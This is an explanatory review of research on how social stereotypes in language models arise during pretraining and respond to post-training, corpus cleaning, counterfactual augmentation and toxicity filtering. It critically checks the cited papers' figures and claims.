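- **Random seeds.** Ten copies of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that share everything except the seed.
- **Pretraining data.** 25 models with a billion parameters each, from a project called DataDecide. They share an architecture and a budget of 100 billion tokens but differ in their text.

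### When the bias appears

These are the CrowS-Pairs scores of OLMo 2 1B at five points. "Before post-training" means the end of midtraining.

| Bias type | Untrained | 7% of pretraining | End of pretraining | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race or colour | 52.6 | 58.5 | 59.4 | 60.0 | 56.3 |
| Gender | 56.9 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 62.2 | 65.6 |
| Nationality | 38.4 | 50.9 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 57.9 |
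| Socioeconomic status | 47.4 | 63.2 | 71.1 | 69.5 | 70.5 |
| Religion | 20.7 | 43.2 | 43.2 | 43.2 | 44.1 |
| Sexual orientation | 28.0 | 43.0 | 44.1 | 48.4 | 40.9 |
| Age | 34.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 60.4 | 60.4 |
| Physical appearance | 43.1 | 66.7 | 62.5 | 68.1 | 70.8 |
| Disability | 52.3 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 72.3 | 70.8 |
| All | 46.1 | 58.1 | 59.7 | 59.7 | 59.7 |

The overall score rose by 12 points in the first 130,000 steps and by less than 2 in the remaining 1.8 million. It had reached 54.9 by step 10,000, about half a percent of the way through pretraining. The model kept getting better at language after step 130,000. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the typical probability it gave the right word rose from 0.15 at that step to 0.21 at the end of pretraining.

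The first column is odd, because an untrained model has learned no associations about religion and should score about 50. The scoring method is probably the reason. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, and this version of the test divides a sentence's log probability by its length in bytes, which favors sentences with longer words, such as "Christian" over "Muslim" or "straight" over "gay". For some bias types, then, 50 is probably not the neutral point. The final religion score of about 43 looks like a slight lean against stereotypes, but it is more than 20 points above the untrained model's score.

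### Word pairs in the corpus

To compare the model's stereotypes with its training text, Yahia and colleagues measured how strongly two words go together by their *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), where P is a frequency in the corpus:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

Two words counted as together if they were within 40 words of each other. Suppose a corpus of a million words contains "Italy" 1,000 times and "lazy" and "diligent" 100 times each, with "lazy" near "Italy" 16 times and "diligent" near it 4 times. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) with "Italy" is log₂ 160 ≈ 7.3 for "lazy" and log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 for "diligent". The difference of 2 means "lazy" is four times as strongly associated with "Italy".

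When they correlated these differences with the model's preferences, they adjusted for sentence length and word frequency, since a model might favour "lazy" just because it is a common word. The correlation that appeared by step 2,000 stayed fairly steady through the rest of pretraining and midtraining, and post-training largely preserved it. It was also clearly positive for most individual bias types.

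*How far can bias go?* (2024) found a similar match with a different measure. The share of women in each occupation in Dolma, a large open corpus, correlated strongly with the share in text generated by OLMo 7B, a model trained on Dolma.

### Swapping the pronouns

Neither result shows that the word pairs cause the bias. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, tested this by editing the text. They took Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and repeated the last 21 billion tokens (7%) of pretraining from an earlier checkpoint, using the same text in the same order but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 63 billion tokens (21%) with this change.

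One test of the effect was WinoBias, a set of sentences that each mention two occupations. In one sentence, a mover asks a librarian where the books are, and the model must choose "him" or "her" to replace "the librarian". A score of 0.5 means no preference for the stereotyped answer. The score fell at all four model sizes, and in the largest model it fell below 0.5, so that model now favored the answer that went against the stereotype. Gender scores on CrowS-Pairs also fell, especially in the larger models, which had started out more biased. Performance on LAMBADA hardly changed.

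This is much better evidence than a correlation, because only the pronouns differed. It also shows that text from the last 7% of pretraining can shift a bias the model acquired near the beginning. But the intervention is a crude correction, because it removes nearly every "he" from the text and it overshot in the largest model. Biderman and colleagues also did not measure how it affected stereotypes other than gender.

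In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made a narrower edit to OLMo 2's pretraining text. They picked out documents that mention an occupation for which the model showed a bias, and swapped only the pronouns that fit the stereotype. The edits covered a short, early stretch of training, from steps 5,500 to 6,000 for the 1B model and steps 2,000 to 2,150 for the 7B model. They narrowed the gap in accuracy between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped WinoBias sentences in both models, both for jobs associated with men and for those associated with women. The effect was larger in the 1B model.

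Both groups stopped training at the end of the edited text. Neither trained the models on the original text again, so these experiments don't show whether the change would last. The one-parameter example suggests that it would fade.

A related experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues, on how a model learns facts such as the capital of France, gives a reason to doubt that editing direct word pairs is enough. When they replaced the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact ("France" and "Paris"), the model learned fewer of those facts, but its accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common answer. To suppress the learning completely, they had to replace every document that mentioned either half, which was 17% to 44% of the text. If stereotypes work the same way, a model could learn some of the link between "nurse" and "she" from documents that never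 mention both. More encouragingly, accuracy on all the other facts barely changed.

### The same text with a different seed

Comparing corpora requires knowing how much scores vary when the corpus stays the same. Across the ten Pythia seeds, overall scores ran from 56.6 to 59.5 on StereoSet and from 48.8 to 52.8 on CrowS-Pairs, where scores for physical appearance ran from 45.8 to 65.3. A researcher who trained only one of these models could therefore report anything from a slight lean against stereotypes about appearance to a strong lean towards them, depending on the seed.

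Most of this variation is probably noise in the test. Only 72 pairs concern physical appearance, so the 19-point range is a difference of 14 pairs. If each of the ten models had chosen at random, with a 57% chance (the average score) of picking the stereotype in each pair, their scores would typically have spanned about 18 points. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), who trained nine of the ten models, similarly attributed the large variance in gender scores to unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias.

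They also found that two of the ten runs, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden spikes in their training loss and stood out on ordinary language tasks. Those two runs have the lowest overall CrowS-Pairs scores in Yahia and colleagues' results, so a run may look less biased only because its training went wrong. Without them, the range of overall scores shrinks from 3.9 points to 2.0.

Picking a seed that happens to score well isn't a way to debias a model either. The seed closest to neutral on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet, and the seeds' ranking kept changing during training. Even fixing the seed doesn't remove all randomness. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated the same stretch of training exactly and got different results, which they attribute to how the work is split across processors.

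### Twenty-five recipes

The 25 DataDecide models have broadly similar bias profiles. On average they scored highest on disability (74.7) and socioeconomic status (67.3) and lowest on sexual orientation (43.1) and religion (44.5). The ten Pythia models, trained on a different corpus, scored highest on the same two bias types and lowest on the same two. But some of this similarity comes from the test, because religion and sexual orientation also score lowest in the untrained models.

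The next table compares the spread between recipes with the spread between seeds, both given as standard deviations in percentage points. The comparison is rough because the seed models are smaller.

| Test and bias type | Ten seeds | 25 recipes |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, all | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Gender | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Religion | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Race or colour | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Nationality | 2.5 | 2.4 |
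| Physical appearance | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| StereoSet, all | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Gender | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Race | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Profession | 1.2 | 0.8 |

On CrowS-Pairs, the choice of pretraining text seems to matter for gender and religion, where scores differ about twice as much between recipes as between seeds. For race, nationality and physical appearance, scores differ between recipes no more than we would expect by chance. This makes many individual comparisons hard to interpret, because Yahia and colleagues scored only one seed per recipe.

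Several of the recipes are versions of Dolma with one source left out. Removing Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50 on both tests but raised race scores on one test and lowered them on the other. Perhaps the two tests measure different aspects of racial bias, or perhaps the changes are noise. Removing FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers, lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score from 56.2 to 55.3 but raised the score for physical appearance. Every removal raised the scores for physical appearance on CrowS-Pairs and religion on StereoSet. These consistent increases may be due to chance, because every removal is compared with the same model, trained on the full Dolma. If that model happened to score low on those two small categories, every removal would seem to make them worse.

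Another set of recipes mixes Dolma with DCLM-Baseline, a filtered collection of web pages:

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.17 | 60.97 |
| 25% | 57.66 | 61.82 |
| 50% | 58.56 | 61.40 |
| 75% | 58.62 | 63.49 |
| 100% | 59.15 | 61.92 |

Yahia and colleagues point to the StereoSet column, where the score neither rises nor falls steadily and one mixture is more stereotyped than either corpus alone. If this pattern is real, a developer couldn't predict the bias of a mixture from the bias of each corpus. But each StereoSet score has a margin of error of about 2 points, and the CrowS-Pairs score rises at every step. A steady rise with some noise would fit both columns.

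Filtering for quality had mixed effects. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one web corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for DCLM-Baseline. The clearest data effect in the study came from the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which selects educational text. The CrowS-Pairs score was 59.2 with all of DCLM-Baseline, 55.4 with the top 10% by this filter, and 52.0 with the top 3%, the lowest of all 25 models. StereoSet scores also fell, from 61.9 to 60.3 and then 60.0. The 7-point drop on CrowS-Pairs is probably real, because it is far larger than the variation between seeds and it grew with the strength of the filter. However, training on educational text doesn't reliably bring scores close to neutral. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu itself, a whole corpus of educational pages, had unremarkable scores of 57.2 on CrowS-Pairs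 and 61.4 on StereoSet.

All 25 recipes draw mainly on modern web text, and several are filtered versions of the same corpus, so they are a poor sample of the text a model could learn from. Dolma without Reddit, for example, still contains many pages by people who share most of Reddit's assumptions about nurses and engineers. The models fine-tuned on novels from different decades, and the one trained only on text from before 1930, gave answers that differed much more, though on different tests. The similarity of the 25 profiles is evidence that swapping one web crawl for another does little, but not that profiles would stay similar if the text came from a very different source. A fair test of that would require training models from scratch on very different writing and scoring them on the same items.

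### What post-training leaves in place

In the first table, OLMo 2 1B has the same overall score before and after post-training, because the totals differ by only one pair out of 1,677. But the score for race fell by 3.7 points and sexual orientation by 7.5, while gender rose by 3.4 and nationality by 4.6. Some of these changes amount to only a few pairs (seven for sexual orientation), but none of them are visible in the total.

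Yahia and colleagues also wanted to know whether post-training changes how the model produces its preferences internally. They used *activation patching*, which works by damaging a model's internal activity and then repairing one piece at a time. The steps for the sentence about lazy or diligent people in Italy are:

1. Run the model normally and record its activity at every word and layer. Measure its preference, which is the log probability of the stereotyped sentence minus that of the other, averaged over sentence length.
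2. Run it again with random noise added to the embedding of "Italy", so that the model can hardly tell which group the sentence is about. The preference shrinks.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the recorded activity at one word and one layer, and see how much of the preference returns:

share recovered = (restored − noisy) / (normal − noisy)

For gender in OLMo 2 1B before post-training, the average preference was 0.241 without noise and 0.145 with noise. Restoring the first layer's activity at the group word brought it back up to about 0.21, recovering 70% of the difference. After post-training, the same step recovered 69%. In OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, all with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, restoring activity helped in much the same places before and after post-training.

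The researchers then repaired the post-trained model with activity recorded from the pretrained one, and vice versa. This worked about as well as using each model's own activity. At the first layer, the share recovered differed by at most 0.024. Post-training therefore seems to leave the internal representation of these stereotypes largely intact.

The first-layer result is weaker evidence than it looks. Activity there is still close to the word's embedding, and post-training had hardly changed the models' parameters, so exchanging that activity was bound to work. The similar curves in later layers are stronger evidence. Noise removed only 40% of the gender preference in OLMo 2. The rest may come from traces of the group word that remained after the noise, or the stereotyped word may be more likely in that sentence whichever group the sentence names. In the second case, part of the score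 doesn't measure a stereotype.

The strength of the preferences rose by 8% for gender and 14% for profession in OLMo 2, and by 10% for profession in Qwen2.5. No other change across the three model families and three bias types (gender, race and profession) was clearly distinguishable from zero.

Sentence pairs can also miss changes that show up when a model writes. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) prompted OLMo 3 7B to write 9,600 stories about workers in 15 occupations, without stating the worker's gender. They tested the base model and the model after each of three post-training stages, and used a second model to judge whether each character was a man or a woman. The odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference tuning and 3.14 times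 after reinforcement learning. If half the base model's characters had been women, a 3.14-fold increase in the odds would raise that share to 76%. Women were more common in the stories than in American labour statistics, except in the most male-dominated jobs.

Some of the first jump may come from a difference in prompts, because the base model had to continue a first-person text while the other models followed an instruction. That difference can't explain the later increases. The fine-tuning text doesn't explain much either, since it contains only 7.7% more female words than male ones.

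These results are compatible with Yahia and colleagues' findings. Gadhia and colleagues report that the base model's occupational stereotypes persisted, so post-training made characters female more often but did not erase the differences between jobs. The StereoSet items in the patching test keep the group fixed and vary the trait, so they would not measure a general shift towards writing about women.

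### Does debiasing have to happen in pretraining?

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires intervention during pretraining and shouldn't rely on post-training. Their results are better evidence for the second claim than for the first. They show that ordinary post-training, which aims to improve instruction following and problem solving, leaves most stereotypes unchanged. But they did not try to debias a model at any stage, and post-training that targets stereotypes might still correct them.

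An association that appears early in pretraining and then levels off may still be able to change. In the one-parameter example, p levels off but moves again when the text changes. The pronoun swap is consistent with this, since it worked on models that had already finished 93% of their pretraining.

There is still a good argument for changing the pretraining text, since a correction made afterwards uses far less text and later training may weaken it. But choosing among existing web corpora would not achieve much, because even the most neutral of the 25 recipes scored 59.4 on StereoSet. A developer who wants a neutral model would have to edit the text deliberately, as Biderman and colleagues did with pronouns, and then check what else had changed.

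## Training on text cleaned of one stereotype

Biderman and colleagues edited pronouns in the pretraining text but measured only gender stereotypes afterwards. Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues (2026), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, also measured stereotypes about other groups. They cleaned English Wikipedia for one group at a time, trained small models on the result, and scored each model on all six groups in the study: women, men, Black people, white people, Christians and Muslims. They cleaned the text in three ways:

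- **Removing stereotypes.** An automatic detector flags sentences that stereotype the target group, and the researchers delete those sentences.
- **Removing mentions.** The researchers delete every sentence that mentions the group, stereotyped or not.
- **Swapping references.** Each mention of a group becomes a mention of its counterpart, so "female" becomes "male" and the reverse. Words for race and religion have no clear opposites, so a language model wrote those replacements.

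The detector was 98% accurate on CrowS-Pairs by a standard combined measure, but Wikipedia sentences are longer and less blunt than the ones in that test. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) reports that another detector of this kind was 93% accurate on StereoSet sentences but 58% accurate on a sample of ordinary training text. The cleaned Wikipedia text may therefore have kept many stereotypes and lost many harmless sentences.

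Zheng and colleagues used TinyBERT (14 million parameters), which fills in hidden words, and GPT-2 (124 million parameters). They pretrained both models on the cleaned text and also gave already trained versions more training on it. They call the second procedure post-training, but "continued training" is clearer because it uses only Wikipedia text and includes none of the stages that turn a model into an assistant. They repeated most of the runs with 5% of Wikipedia.

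### Effects on the targeted group

This table shows the StereoSet stereotype score (SS) for the group each cleaning targeted, after pretraining on all of Wikipedia. A score of 50 is neutral.

| Target | TinyBERT baseline | Stereotypes removed | Mentions removed | References swapped | GPT-2 baseline | Stereotypes removed | Mentions removed | References swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
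| Women | 51.5 | 50.0 | 47.8 | 49.6 | 56.3 | 55.8 | 49.7 | 52.9 |
| Men | 51.8 | 49.6 | 45.9 | 49.6 | 57.0 | 54.4 | 52.5 | 55.4 |
| Black people | 53.2 | 51.4 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 55.6 | 53.3 | 52.5 | 53.3 |
| White people | 53.4 | 53.1 | 53.0 | 52.5 | 54.1 | 53.6 | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Christians | 60.2 | 57.7 | 48.1 | 50.5 | 60.3 | 57.9 | 54.3 | 55.5 |
| Muslims | 64.3 | 61.1 | 57.1 | 58.2 | 56.0 | 55.4 | 53.9 | 59.2 |

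In 33 of the 36 cases, the score ended closer to 50 than the baseline. Many of the individual changes are small, but so many scores are unlikely to have moved toward 50 by chance. In two of the three exceptions, removing mentions of women or men moved TinyBERT's score past 50 and left it slightly farther from 50 than before. In the third, swapping religious references raised GPT-2's score for Muslims. The language modelling score (LMS) stayed within about two points of the baseline for TinyBERT and about three for GPT-2.

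Removing mentions usually had the largest effect, but that effect is also the hardest to interpret. A model trained on text without the word "Muslim" learns very little about Muslims, so its score may be close to 50 only because its choices are random. The overall LMS can't rule this out, because only a small share of its items concern any one group. An LMS for each group would help, but Zheng and colleagues report only the overall figure.

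They also write that continued training generally reduces the target's score more than pretraining does. For GPT-2, their tables mostly show the opposite. Removing mentions of women lowered the score for women by 6.6 points in pretraining, but by only 0.5 points (from 61.1 to 60.6) in continued training. One would expect this, because text that doesn't mention women contains little to contradict what the model has already learned about them. TinyBERT's scores changed about as much in continued training as in pretraining, and it is unclear why the two models differ.

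### Effects on everyone else

Zheng and colleagues' main claim is that cleaning the text for one group often worsens stereotypes about other groups. The pretraining runs in the table above also produced 144 scores for groups that the cleaning did not target. Compared with the baseline, 94 of these scores ended closer to 50, 48 ended farther away, and two did not change. Harmful side effects were therefore common, though about half as common as improvements.

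Some of both may be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues trained each model once, with a single random seed, and did no significance tests, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Scores varied across the ten seeds in Yahia and colleagues' study even though the text stayed the same, and several of the side effects that Zheng and colleagues point to are very small. For example, removing stereotypes about men raised TinyBERT's score for women from 51.5 to 51.9.

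A baseline that scores unusually high or low by chance can also make many runs appear to change in the same direction. TinyBERT's score for Muslims fell by two to three and a half points in all six runs that removed stereotypes. It fell further after the removal of stereotypes about women or men than after the removal of those about Muslims. Perhaps removing any stereotypes reduces the model's bias against Muslims, but a baseline that happened to score high would produce the same pattern.

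The paper's text also contradicts its tables on one of the main examples. Zheng and colleagues write that pretraining TinyBERT without mentions of women increased stereotyping of Christians, but their table shows the score for Christians falling from 60.2 to 56.6. The score did rise in continued training, from 56.5 to 60.1, so they may have named the wrong stage. In the same continued-training results, the columns for removing mentions of Muslims and for removing stereotypes about Muslims are identical, which looks like a copying error.

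The CrowS-Pairs results have a different problem, which is that the TinyBERT baseline was probably not trained in the same way as the other models. Its CrowS-Pairs scores are identical in all four TinyBERT settings, while its StereoSet scores differ, which suggests that Zheng and colleagues trained a separate baseline on unaltered text for each StereoSet setting. Compared with the CrowS-Pairs baseline, religious stereotyping rose in all 15 models pretrained on the full text, from 46.7 to 60 or more in 13 of them, and racial stereotyping fell in all 15. Swapping "he" and "she" and deleting mentions of Muslims are unlikely to have both had these effects.

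Two of the side effects have better support, because they stand out from the other cleaned models and not only from a baseline:

- After continued training without mentions of women, GPT-2's score for men rose from 63.2 to 65.4. In the 11 other runs that removed stereotypes or mentions, it stayed between 62.9 and 63.8. The score for women, the intended target, fell by only half a point. With 5% of the text, the score for men also rose, from 62.4 to 64.1, but in pretraining it did not change.
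- TinyBERT had its highest CrowS-Pairs score on religion, between 71 and 76, when the researchers removed mentions of Black people. Removing mentions of any other group gave a lower score, and this held in all four settings. If the order were random, the odds of one group coming first all four times would be 1 in 216.

The first of these has a plausible explanation. Deleting every sentence that mentions women also deletes the sentences that mention both women and men, so the remaining text mentions men mostly alongside other men. The second is harder to explain and does not appear in GPT-2. Several hundred scores will also include a few striking patterns by chance, so someone should repeat the experiment with more seeds before relying on this one.

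### One test on a larger model

Zheng and colleagues also continued training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Wikipedia without mentions of women. They chose women because Llama 2's score for them was the highest of the six.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 70.72 | 66.30 |
| Men | 65.48 | 65.01 |
| Black people | 64.14 | 65.43 |
| White people | 67.70 | 65.12 |
| Christians | 69.75 | 71.03 |
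| Muslims | 59.50 | 55.50 |
| Overall SS | 64.63 | 62.97 |
| LMS | 90.74 | 89.71 |

Zheng and colleagues emphasise the increases for Black people and Christians, about 1.3 points each, and conclude that side effects persist in large models. Across the study, scores for Christians tend to differ by multiples of about 1.2 points, so the increase for Christians probably comes from one changed answer.

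The score for Muslims fell by 4.0 points, nearly as much as the score for women (4.4), although the cleaning had nothing to do with Muslims. More training on Wikipedia may lower several of these scores, whichever sentences are removed. Zheng and colleagues do not report giving Llama 2 the same amount of training on unaltered Wikipedia, so we can't tell how much of the improvement for women came from the cleaning.

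### Can word counts explain the side effects?

Side effects may arise partly because removing text about one group also changes how often stereotypes about other groups appear. Zheng and colleagues argue, for two reasons, that this can't be the full explanation.

Zheng and colleagues first argue that if some sentences stereotype both men and Christians, removing stereotypes about either group should reduce stereotyping of both. They report that removing stereotypes about men from the training text lowered TinyBERT's score for Christians, but removing stereotypes about Christians raised its score for men.

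Overlap between stereotypes can produce effects of different sizes. If 1,000 sentences stereotype men, 200 stereotype Christians and 50 do both, then removing the sentences that stereotype men also removes a quarter of those that stereotype Christians, while removing the sentences that stereotype Christians removes only a twentieth of those that stereotype men. But overlap alone can't make one effect an improvement and the other a deterioration, so the argument would be sound if the data supported it.

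In the cited full-text runs, cleaning the text of one stereotype did not worsen the other. Cleaning for men left the score for Christians at 60.19, and cleaning for Christians moved the score for men from 51.8 to 49.7, closer to the neutral score of 50. The reported pattern of one score falling as the other rises appears in the runs on 5% of Wikipedia, where the score for Christians fell from 56.6 to 54.1 and the score for men rose from 48.1 to 52.2. The score for men moved from 1.9 points below neutral to 2.2 above, so the bias changed direction but did not grow much. These models were also poor at language, with a language modeling score (LMS) between 62 and 66.

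The second argument is about swapping. Exchanging references to Black and white people neither adds nor removes sentences about Christians, so the share of stereotyped sentences about Christians should stay the same. Zheng and colleagues report that TinyBERT's score for Christians went up anyway. Here too, the score rose in the 5% run (from 56.6 to 59.0) but fell in the full-text run. Another full-text run does support their argument, since swapping gender words raised the score for Black people from 53.2 to 54.5 and for white people from 53.4 to 55.8.

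Even if that increase is real, it rules out only the simplest explanation based on word counts. A gender swap turns sentences about Black men into sentences about Black women, which keeps the number of sentences about Black people the same but changes the words around "Black". A language model learns from all of those words. Nadkarni and colleagues' experiment with facts also suggests that a model can learn a link from documents that mention only one half of it. A better test would compare the scores with a full count of which words occur together before and after the cleaning. Zheng and colleagues recommend this kind of analysis for future work.

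They also looked inside the models for another explanation, using attention rollout. Attention is the mechanism that lets a language model's representation of one word draw on other words in the text. Attention rollout combines the attention weights from all the layers to estimate how much each input word contributes overall. The cleaned models and their baselines had very similar attention patterns, even where the stereotype scores had changed. So the cleaned models seem to draw on the same words as the baselines but treat them differently, though where that difference lies is unknown.

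### Adding the opposite sentence

*Counterfactual data augmentation* (CDA) adds a gender-reversed copy of every sentence that contains a gendered word. For example, if the corpus contains "The nurse said she was late", CDA adds "The nurse said he was late". It differs from swapping mainly because it keeps the original sentence in the corpus.

Suppose "nurse" occurs in 80 sentences with "she" and 20 with "he", and "engineer" the other way round. The ways of editing the text then give these results:

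| Edit | Nurse: she / he | Share of "she" | Engineer: she / he | Share of "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 / 20 | 80% | 20 / 80 | 20% |
| Swap every pronoun | 20 / 80 | 20% | 80 / 20 | 80% |
| Add a reversed copy of every sentence | 100 / 100 | 50% | 100 / 100 | 50% |
| Add only female copies of male sentences | 100 / 20 | 83% | 100 / 80 | 56% |

A complete swap reverses the stereotype, and some of Zheng and colleagues' results fit this. When they swapped gender words in GPT-2's pretraining text, its CrowS-Pairs gender score fell from 51.2 to 40.5, well below the neutral score of 50. TinyBERT scored between 42.8 and 46.2 after gender swaps in all four settings. StereoSet gender scores stayed closer to 50, so the two tests again give different results for how far the bias moved.

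CDA with copies in both directions brings the share to exactly 50%, whatever it was before. Trhlik and colleagues tested its effect on models pretrained from scratch on the corpus of the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train good models on about as many words as a child hears by the age of 13. The corpus has 100 million words of speech to children, subtitles, books and other text, and words for men appear in it twice as often as words for women. Training one model took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, so the researchers could train a new model for each change to the text.

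CDA made the corpus 59% larger. To check whether any benefit came just from repeating sentences, Trhlik and colleagues trained another model on a corpus with the same number of randomly chosen duplicates. They scored bias with the same average of two tests as in their projection experiments. The model trained on the unaltered corpus picked up bias early in training. CDA clearly kept bias lower, while random duplicates reduced it only a little. The CDA and random-duplicate models both learned grammar and general knowledge more slowly at first, so the repetition probably caused the slowdown. The CDA result held up with four different seeds.

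This is good evidence that balancing the text reduces measured bias in a model that learns from it. The seeds and the control make it more convincing than any single result in Zheng and colleagues' study, although it covers only one small model. It does not show whether other stereotypes stayed the same, because the bias measure combines all groups, and a decrease in gender bias could hide an increase in bias about one religion.

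CDA can cause such an increase by copying more sentences about one topic than another. Suppose a corpus has 100 sentences that link Black people with sport and 100 that link them with science, and 60 of the first kind but only 20 of the second contain a gendered word. CDA copies each gendered sentence with the gender swapped, which leaves 160 sentences about sport and 120 about science. This balances the genders, but the text now associates Black people more strongly with sport than before. In this case, word counts would completely explain the side effect, and a developer could check for it before training.

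Trhlik and colleagues also tried a broader version, in which a language model randomly changes the gender or race of people in the corpus. It altered 85% of the passages, mostly by changing gender. Training on the rewritten text reduced bias more than CDA did and slightly improved the resulting model's language. The researchers suggest that the rewriting added variety and may have repaired some poorly written sentences. If the repairs explain the improvement, the better language has little to do with debiasing.

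### Balanced text for an existing model

Görge and colleagues used a similar method for fine-tuning. They removed strong stereotypes about women and men from a text collection, then added female versions of sentences about men but no male versions of sentences about women. They fine-tuned three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the resulting text.

They also fine-tuned each model on a similar amount of unaltered text. This is the comparison missing from the Llama 2 test, and it changed the conclusion. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B, where "plain" swaps simply replace words from a list, and for "checked" swaps a language model also judges whether the new sentence makes sense:

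| Measure | Before fine-tuning | Unaltered text | Plain swaps | Checked swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs (neutral: 50) | 64.1 | 60.3 | 63.1 | 62.5 |
| Gender bias on ambiguous questions (neutral: 0) | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Female share, jobs associated with women | 71% | 60% | 85% | 74% |
| Female share, jobs associated with men | 21% | 20% | 64% | 47% |
| Correct on a common-sense test | 60.0% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.6% |

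The two rows about jobs come from unfinished sentences such as "The nurse is a", which each model completed 100 times. Görge and colleagues give the distance from an even split, converted here into shares. On the first two rows, the models fine-tuned on cleaned text look less biased than the original model, but the one fine-tuned on unaltered text looks even less biased. Without that comparison, the cleaning would seem to have caused an improvement that came from fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning also accounts for the lower common-sense score.

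The cleaning did affect the completions. For jobs associated with men, fine-tuning on text with checked swaps raised the female share from 21% to 47%, close to an even split, while fine-tuning on unaltered text left it at 20%. But for jobs associated with women, the checked swaps also raised the female share, to 74%, while unaltered text lowered it to 60%. The same pattern appears in the last row of the table about nurses and engineers, where adding only female copies corrects "engineer" but makes "nurse" slightly worse. Biderman and colleagues' one-way pronoun change overshot for a similar reason.

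Swapping words also produces many bad sentences. A reviewer judged 100 results of each method, and only 40% of the plain gender swaps were correct, compared with 77% of the checked ones. For religion, the figures were 6% and 46%. Changing "he" to "she" in a sentence about an engineer is usually harmless, but a sentence that mentions a religion is usually about that religion, so a sentence about Easter becomes false if it names Muslims instead of Christians. Checking removes many such errors but leaves few usable sentences. For religion, it reduced the imbalance between groups in the text by only 7%, compared with 47% for plain swaps. CDA therefore suits gender better than most other characteristics.

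### Deleting toxic text or rewriting it

Developers more often filter pretraining text for toxicity, meaning insults, slurs and other abuse, than for stereotypes. Trhlik and colleagues tested whether this also reduces stereotyping. About 3.4% of the sentences in the BabyLM corpus were toxic or hateful according to automatic classifiers. They trained models on three altered versions:

| Change to the corpus | Stereotyping | Language performance |
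|---|---|---|
| A language model (Llama 3.3 70B) rewrites the toxic sentences | Slightly lower | Slightly better |
| Toxic sentences deleted | Clearly lower | Slightly worse |
| The same number of harmless sentences deleted | Not nearly as low as with toxic sentences deleted | About as bad as with toxic sentences deleted |

Filtering lowered performance because it left less text to train on, but it reduced stereotyping mostly because the deleted sentences were toxic. Deleting harmless sentences instead of toxic ones separated these two effects. Trhlik and colleagues plot the results without giving exact scores and describe repeated runs only for CDA, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

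Rewriting helped surprisingly little. The researchers suggest that it may have added the rewriting model's own style and biases to the corpus. Another possible reason is that the researchers instructed the model to keep the meaning of each sentence, so a hostile remark about a group could become a polite remark that makes the same point. If that explains the result, stereotyping depends more on the claims made about people than on how rudely they are worded, and a filter for rude words would miss much of the problem.

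### What filters remove along with the abuse

Filters can also discard text that nobody meant to lose. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four filters from the research literature on English web pages and compared how often they flagged sentences about different groups:

| Filter | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
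| List of sexual words | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| List of slurs | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.5% | 25.5% | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT, an abuse classifier | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

These rates do not mean that the filters would remove half of all writing about men, because the sample clearly contains far more flagged text than the ordinary web. Stranisci and colleagues describe it as sentences that at least one filter had flagged, though that can't be quite right, since the rates for men add up to only 77%. The differences between groups are more informative, and nearly all of them come from the list of sexual words, which developers had used to filter C4, a large web corpus. The list flags any sentence containing a listed word, whatever the context. It flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mention Central Americans. That rate may come from a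 particular kind of page, such as escort advertising, more than from ordinary writing about the region.

Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. One such sentence praised two characters in a story, a lesbian and a drag queen. The 88.5% figure probably overstates how often filters are wrong, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. Two students are also a narrow basis for judging what is harmful, as Stranisci and colleagues acknowledge.

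This kind of filter is a concern for debiasing because it may partly repeat Zheng and colleagues' removal of mentions. It removes harmless sentences about women or transgender people along with abusive ones, so the model learns about those groups from a smaller and less typical sample. Stranisci and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered text, so it is unknown how much this changes a bias profile. The four filters differed so much in how they treated the groups that a developer could avoid much of the imbalance by choosing another filter, or by first checking a filter's flag rates for each group.

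### Bias in text that never mentions the group

All these methods rely on finding the source of a stereotype in what the text says about people, which is not always possible. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, found that training text written by another language model can pass on a bias against a social group even when no example mentions that group. A search of such text for group names, slurs or stereotyped sentences would find nothing to remove.

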